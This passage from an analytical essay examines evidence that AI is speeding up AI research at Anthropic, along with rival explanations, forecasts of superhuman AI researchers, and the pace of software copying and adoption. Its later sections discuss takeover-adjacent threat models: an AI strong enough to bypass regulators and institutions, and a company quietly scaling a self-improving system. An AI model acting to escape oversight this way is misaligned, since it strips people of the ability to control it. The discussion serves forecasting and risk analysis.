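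To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI has to speed up research by much more than a factor of two. By Ho and colleagues' figures, compute adds 0.23 units of ability a year and algorithms add 0.30. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to add 0.83 units a year to double the total, or 2.8 times their old contribution. Cotra (2026) reaches a similar figure of 2 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If labour and compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

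Even this may be too low by now, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra guesses that keeping up the doubled pace would take the equivalent of about ten times the human labour. She compares this to a researcher who does ten days of work every day. That is much better than having ten researchers, who would have to divide the work and coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelve times.

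However, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, and people would be much less likely to imagine a twelvefold gain than a small one, but the staff estimates' agreement with the calculation is still only weak support for it.

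Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a reader would need to estimate r. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

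Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR publicly said it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Without the evidence behind it, this statement is expert testimony, but it deserves some weight, particularly since METR had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

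Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is met if progress is, or seems likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

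### Other explanations of the speed-up

nostalgebraist doubts that AI research assistants caused the change, and suspects that Anthropic simply got in late 2025 the speed-up that reasoning models had brought OpenAI in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because they were then much too weak. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the reasoning one, the best models in the industry should by now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have had a single doubling.

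This explanation fits METR's finding that the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other companies. We'd expect that drop if the comparison period already contained OpenAI's faster progress. METR offers two other possible reasons for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. But a factor of 1.4 is about half of a factor of 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, so a late change at Anthropic may leave about half of the speed-up unexplained.

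nostalgebraist's explanation also has a problem with timing. Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, well before its trend changed. The company might have scaled up this training only months later, but nothing in the public data shows that it did. METR's 80 per cent also refers to the speed-up in late 2026, not to how it began. Better training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have kept it going.

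Future data could show whether the faster pace came from a single change in training or from AI assistance. A single change should produce a steeper line that stays straight until the new method's easy gains run out. If AI assistance is the cause and r is high enough, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. A straight line wouldn't rule out AI assistance, though, because Cotra's argument implies that AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

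Part of the change could also be the jump that dprkay sees at the Mythos models. Mowshowitz agrees that someone looking only at public models could see a jump there and no other change in pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

Tadepalli accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, but thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the speed-up. A company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong reason to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's formula, when labour and research compute increase by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. If Anthropic increased research compute in this proportion, applying the 55 per cent to METR's 80 per cent reduces AI's share of the speed-up to 44 per cent. METR found that training compute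 did not grow faster, but this does not rule out an increase in research compute, because a company can shift chips to experiments without making its final training runs larger.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives and has no direct record of it. But if he is right, the speed-up is less alarming as evidence of a software-only feedback loop, because Anthropic can't keep increasing its research compute that quickly without many more chips.

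OpenAI's data also raise doubts about how much AI speeds up research overall. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to speed up less because research has many other bottlenecks. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

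Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that a later report from OpenAI should lower confidence in METR's estimate. Researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900 per cent since July, and the amount of code per person might naively suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 reasons that if AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, it should also have a large effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind.

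A flat number of experiments is consistent with a compute bottleneck, though researchers could also be running larger or better-chosen ones. OpenAI has sped up on at least one measure, the prediction of text, where Cotra and Denain found a sharp break in early 2026. But gw's explanation is that delayed human research arrived all at once, which could happen without help from AI. There was also enough time for a larger training run, since the two main models involved were five or six months apart and such runs usually take three or four. So OpenAI's record neither confirms nor contradicts METR's explanation of Anthropic's progress.

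### Forecasts based on METR's estimate

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). This speed-up is five months ahead of the one in their scenario.

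They then forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than keep the best ones in the world and do without AI. These are the results of their main methods:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
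| Extending the growing research benefit of each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

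Most of these methods rely on a short stretch of data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. METR's report was also the biggest single influence on the group's views. Under the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, and discuss several possible faults in it. But the February 2027 forecast is based on the few simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up research this much, and those are the wrong histories to use if nostalgebraist or Tadepalli is right about the cause.

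Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then explode. METR's findings made him much more confident that full automation is close, but only moderately more confident of an explosion. For an explosion to happen, more capable AI has to provide much more research labour, that labour has to speed up research even if compute is scarce, and the research has to produce a large further gain in capability.

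Davidson thinks the evidence is strongest for the first, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have brought a large gain in research labour. On the second, he argues that a doubling of the pace rules out the tightest bottlenecks that some economists have proposed. Under the stricter formula above, research on a fixed stock of chips can speed up by at most 2.2 times, but doubling overall progress seems to need a research speed-up of about 2.8 times. This inference fails if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute, as Tadepalli suspects. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

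### A change of slope instead of a jump

Whatever caused Anthropic's speed-up, most of it is a change in the slope of a trend. A developer that makes two years of progress in one year ends up one year ahead of the old trend, and can do so through a series of models that are each only slightly better than the last. Even a dramatic acceleration would therefore barely count as a discontinuity. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20 per cent chance that, once AI can do all AI research, it will compress more than ten years of progress into less than one. Exactly ten years of progress in one year would put AI nine years ahead of trend, just short of AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

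The historical rarity of level jumps is therefore very weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, which can happen without them. Christiano's argument that a weaker AI will come first also helps little, because it is about how smooth the acceleration will be, not how fast.

Past changes in a trend's slope are a better reference class for this mechanism than sudden jumps, and they have been at least as large as the change METR describes. After the printing press, book production grew 2.4 times as fast. A century at that pace put production 142 years ahead of the old trend, a bigger lead than many of AI Impacts' large discontinuities produced. Average yearly gains in the airspeed record rose about eightfold, which is enough to put the record 100 years ahead of its old trend in 14 years. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would need 111 years to get that far ahead.

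Sharp changes in growth rate seem to have been about as common as large jumps. Grace found them in 15 of the 38 trends, or 39 per cent, and found large robust jumps in 32 per cent. The figure for jumps had to be divided by four to correct for how AI Impacts chose its trends. If the same correction applies here, the rate for technology in general is about 10 per cent, but that is a guess. Nobody has worked out how often such changes happen per year. AI has already had at least one, when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

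These precedents make a twofold speed-up in AI unsurprising, but they can't show whether it will lead to another, because building a faster aircraft did not speed up the design of the next one. In the model, but not in the aircraft case, each improvement shortens the wait for the next if r is high enough.

The closest precedent for such a loop is the world economy. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer showed that for most of human history, the world's population grew faster the larger it was. His explanation was that more people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology fed more people. This is the same model with people in place of AI researchers. The loop also produced the largest changes in growth rate on record. Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 909 years once they farmed, and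 every 6.3 years in the industrial era.

The feedback loop between population and technology was real, but extrapolating it would have been a serious mistake. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of population data and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has slowed since. The loop broke because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so better technology no longer produced a proportionate number of new people.

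AI could restore the link between income and the number of researchers, since a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI researcher. Some economists therefore think AI could make world growth accelerate again. But this feedback loop is slower than one in which AI improves software, because it depends on factories, power stations and sales of AI services. AI Impacts looked for precedents and found almost no time when world output doubled without a slower doubling shortly before it, which suggests that feedback loops running through the whole economy build up gradually. The economic record is much less informative about a loop that runs entirely inside one company's computers, where the next improvement might take weeks and need no customers.

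## Does software spread fast enough to make AI's arrival sudden?

Some people expect AI to arrive suddenly because a company that has trained an AI model can copy it onto more computers within hours. A single success could therefore soon lead to a huge number of capable machines. By contrast, the shipbuilders who finished the *Great Eastern* would have needed years to build another.

Nuclear weapons, the largest jump among past technologies, did not spread cheaply, because every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts this with AI models, which spread cheaply once released. The models still need chips to run, but a developer able to train a powerful model already has many chips.

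Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations over 90 days. It then runs the model on the same chips, equally efficiently, and each copy needs 10^15 operations a second to work at a person's pace:

10^26 ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second

1.3 × 10^19 ÷ 10^15 ≈ 13,000 copies

The copies can work 168 hours a week, so they would work as many hours as about 54,000 people with 40-hour jobs. The least certain assumption is that each copy needs 10^15 operations a second. If a copy needs ten times as many, the company can run only 1,300 copies, and if it needs a tenth as many, the company can run 130,000. Chips also tend to be less efficient at running a model than at training one, because they spend more time fetching data from memory. But a large company owns more chips than it uses for one training run.

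### When copying causes a jump

AI Impacts replies that almost every product, and software especially, takes much less work to reproduce than to develop, so if easy copying caused jumps, they would be common. Jumps are rare because people usually already have many copies of something slightly worse. A new music player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good.

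The same is true of the 13,000 copies if they replace 13,000 copies of an older model. Suppose each new copy does 10 per cent more work than an old one. The company gains the work of 1,300 old copies, but its total output rises by only 10 per cent. If each new copy did ten times as much work, output would rise tenfold, but the new model would have been a jump before anyone copied it, and copying would only have made the effects larger.

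AI Impacts accepted that human-level AI would have spread very quickly if it had been developed when the group was writing, because it would have been far more useful than what most computers were doing. That is less true now that companies run AI on an enormous scale. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI's systems handled 50 times as many tokens in October 2024 as in November 2023. The number of ChatGPT users only about tripled in that time.

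The reply fails if something other than chips limited use of the older model. Suppose the old copies make so many mistakes that people have to check their work, and one person can check ten copies. A company with 100 qualified staff can then use only 1,000 copies, even if it has enough chips to run 13,000. If the next model is only just reliable enough to work unchecked, the company can run all 13,000, and its output rises at least thirteenfold even though each copy is only slightly better.

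A gradualist can answer that the need for checking should fall gradually, so that one person oversees ten copies, then 30, then 100. This is plausible for customer emails, where checking a sample is enough. It is less plausible for work in which a single mistake could be disastrous, because people have to check all of that work until the AI is reliable enough to need no checking.

AI Impacts also argues that people adopt a new product gradually when they already have one that is nearly as good. AI users often switch faster than that. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. That is similar to the pace of an ordinary software update. Half of eligible iPhones switched to iOS 18 in about five weeks, and 70 per cent in about five months. Google's users switched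 less consistently. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still the most used Gemini model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 had come out, although its share fell below half within about a month. Fast switching removes a delay that used to spread improvements out, though it can't turn a small improvement into a large one.

### How long technologies take to reach half the population

How quickly people replace one AI model with another is different from how quickly they start using AI. The table shows how many years each technology took to go from its first mass-market product or service to use by half of American households or, for the smartphone and generative AI, half of American adults. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material on request.

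| Technology | Launch | Half reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1877 | 1946 | 69 |
| Electricity | 1882 | about 1924 | about 42 |
| Personal computer | 1981 | 2000 | 19 |
| Internet | 1995 | 2001 | 6 |
| Smartphone | 2007 | about 2012 | about 5 |
| Generative AI, any use | 2022 | spring 2025 | 2.5 |
| Generative AI, for work | 2022 | not by spring 2026 | more than 3.5 |

The telephone figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003), and the computer and internet figures from Day, Janus and Davis's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (2005). The electricity figures are the least certain. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* dates the first commercial power station to 1882, but its first figure for homes is from 1940, when 78.7 per cent had electric light. Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*, a study guide, puts the share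 of homes with electricity at 35 per cent in 1920 and 68 per cent in 1929, and a straight line between those points passes 50 per cent in 1924. Pew Research Center surveys found that 46 per cent of adults owned a smartphone in early 2012 and 56 per cent in spring 2013.

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* reports that half of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2025, and 61.8 per cent a year later. They put adoption at work at 45.2 per cent of employed adults in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup uses a broader measure, and its February 2026 survey had already found half of employees using some form of AI in their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

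The 2.5-year figure depends on the survey method and the launch date chosen. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) put adoption in late 2024 at 39.6 per cent, about six points lower than their current series does for the same period. If the lower figure was right and the gap has stayed the same, adoption passed 50 per cent around the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch. Counting from GPT-3's release in 2020 would make it about five years, the same as for smartphones. Generative AI has spread quickly on any of these counts, but it may not have spread much faster than the smartphone.

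Epoch AI also compared the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier technologies. Among technologies that eventually reached 70 per cent of American households, the time this took fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives about 12 years to reach half of households. Generative AI took about a fifth as long to reach half of adults, so the historical data would have been a poor guide to how quickly people would adopt it. However, the trend is based mainly on household electronics, which people have to buy and install.

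### AI's head start

People could use ChatGPT immediately on devices they already owned. Bick and colleagues note that 96.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022. Early computer users had to buy expensive machines, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. Comparing the speed of ChatGPT's spread with that of electricity therefore credits AI with the earlier work of building the networks and devices it runs on.

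Older technologies differed in the same way. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* attributes the telephone's slow spread to its need for wiring and radio's rapid spread to the lack of that need. During the Depression, the share of households with a telephone fell from 41.6 per cent in 1929 to 31.3 per cent in 1933 and did not recover until 1942. The share with a radio rose from 39 per cent in 1930 to 73 per cent in 1940.

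Physical products can also spread about as quickly as AI once enough people want them. Television went from 44.7 per cent of American households in January 1953 to 64.5 per cent in January 1955, or 9.9 points a year. Generative AI went from 44.6 per cent of adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, or 9.8 points a year. AI spread faster in its first two years, when a free product on existing devices reached over 40 per cent of adults.

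It is fairer to compare ChatGPT's launch with those of other apps. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and the only faster products Epoch AI could find were Threads and perhaps the game Pokémon Go. Neither transformed the economy, so reaching many people quickly is not enough to do that.

Generative AI has spread only slightly faster at work than the personal computer did. About 25 per cent of workers used a computer for their job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC, and 26.5 per cent used generative AI for theirs two years after ChatGPT. Outside work, the figures were 5 per cent for computers and 34 per cent for AI. Generative AI's unusually fast spread in those years was therefore mostly outside work, where it does less to change economic production.

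### Trying AI, using it often and reorganising work

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90 per cent of Americans who use generative AI use it every week, but only about a quarter use it daily. Since 62 per cent of adults use it, about 55 per cent of adults are weekly users and 15 per cent are daily users. Daily use is therefore still far below half of adults, four years after launch.

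Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers used AI during 1 to 5 per cent of all their working hours in late 2024. Users said it saved them an average of 5.4 per cent of their working time. Since 26.5 per cent of workers used it, the saving for the whole workforce was 0.265 × 5.4 ≈ 1.4 per cent of working hours. If users still saved the same share of their time, adoption of 45 per cent would raise the total to only about 2.4 per cent. The average user probably saves more now because AI has improved so much since 2024. However, the savings figures rest on users' own estimates, which can be badly wrong.

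People who do the same work also use AI unevenly. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". A St. Louis Fed column (2026) on their research reports that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40 per cent of occupations. The gap is proportionally larger for individual tasks. In more than 40 per cent of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but at least half do so in less than 3 per cent of tasks.

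Estimates of AI adoption among firms depend heavily on whether small firms count as much as large ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. TechInformed compares this with an estimate of 78 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of firms but only 26.6 per cent of employment, and large employers have adopted AI sooner.

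Few of the remaining firms seem to be in a hurry to adopt AI. A survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026 implied that a net 4 per cent of firms would start using it within three years. In most of those countries, firms expected to use less generative AI. These answers don't suggest that businesses are preparing for a sudden change, though executives may be poor at predicting their own use of a technology that changes this quickly.

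Using AI for a task is also much easier than redesigning a business around it. The electrification of factories is the standard example. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else the same, which saved them little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. This took roughly 40 years from the opening of Edison's first power station. An office worker who uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report is in a similar position to the owner who replaced only the engine.

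### Two readings of slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the history of factories to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society. They expect AI's impact to be gradual even if methods improve quickly, because people have to learn new skills, firms have to reorganise and regulators have to approve risky uses.

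They also think slow diffusion slows the technology's development. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to learn from real journeys, and they could add more cars only as the existing ones proved safe. If most valuable abilities depend on this kind of experience, AI's development can't get far ahead of its use. The argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and developers can train a model without customers.

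Makrehchi also argues that institutions have always eventually absorbed technological change, and proposes a test of whether AI is different. AI follows the usual pattern if labour markets, education and law adapt to it within years, and breaks the pattern if it overwhelms them within months. So far the usual pattern fits better. But the test can detect a break only after it has begun, when it may be too late for a warning.

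Yudkowsky accepts that institutions are slow, but he thinks this makes Christiano's slow takeoff less likely. In his comments on Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that weaker AI won't have time to change the economy much before stronger AI arrives. The longer regulators and reluctant employers hold back the weaker systems, the more abrupt the eventual change will seem.

An example shows how the two readings differ. Suppose today's AI could raise output by 30 per cent once fully adopted, and adoption rises evenly over 15 years. If a far more powerful AI arrives after three years, today's AI will have raised output by only 30 × 3/15 = 6 per cent by then. If the powerful AI also has to spread through firms and regulators over 15 years, its impact will be gradual too, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it can act without them, the world will go from a 6 per cent gain to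 an overwhelming one with little in between.

Slow adoption today therefore fits both views. They differ over how soon much stronger AI will arrive and whether it will need institutions' cooperation. Yudkowsky expects delays to last until an AI is powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy. He also doubts that alarming progress would make authorities act faster. He cites Covid, when governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. The pandemic is also partly evidence against him, since regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year, far sooner than usual.

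Institutions probably delay beneficial uses more than harmful ones. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it relies on an AI, but a criminal can use one to break into the hospital's computers without any of these. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, forced defenders to respond before most businesses had reorganised anything around AI. This shows that slow adoption is little protection against abilities that can be used without permission, though it doesn't show that an AI could take over by itself.

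### Use inside AI companies

An AI company can start using a new model for its own research as soon as training finishes, without finding customers or waiting for regulators to approve a product. Its staff already know how to use AI, and much of their work is programming and running experiments, which are easier to hand over to AI than surgery or driving. In the earlier example, the company could assign all 13,000 copies to research on the next model before anyone outside knew the current one existed.

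Yudkowsky describes something similar as one of many possible paths. A company uses an early system to help with a dozen experiments, then uses its successor to improve the system itself. The results are so good that the company gives it ten times as many processors while the staff argue about whether to tell an outsider. Almost none of this would appear in a survey of AI use, in company revenue or in world output until the stronger system affected something outside the company.

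The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, whose staff informally estimated the effect of AI at about twelve times their own labour. American workers in 2024 reported that AI saved them 1.4 per cent of their hours. The figures are two years apart and both rely on people's impressions, but they differ far too much for a national average to be a useful guide to what AI can do for the companies that build it.

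Those companies still need customers or investors to pay for chips, and a chip running an AI researcher can't serve a customer at the same time. If businesses adopt AI as slowly as their executives expect, revenue may limit how many copies those companies can afford to use for research. More copies also help less when experiments limit the pace of research, as they may at OpenAI.

Smooth progress could also look sudden to outsiders if a company keeps its models private. Suppose a company improves its AI steadily but releases nothing for two years. Its next release will give the public two years of progress at once, even though it is exactly on trend. If AI had doubled the pace of research during those two years, the release would be only two years ahead of trend, but businesses and governments would have to adapt to four years of progress at once.
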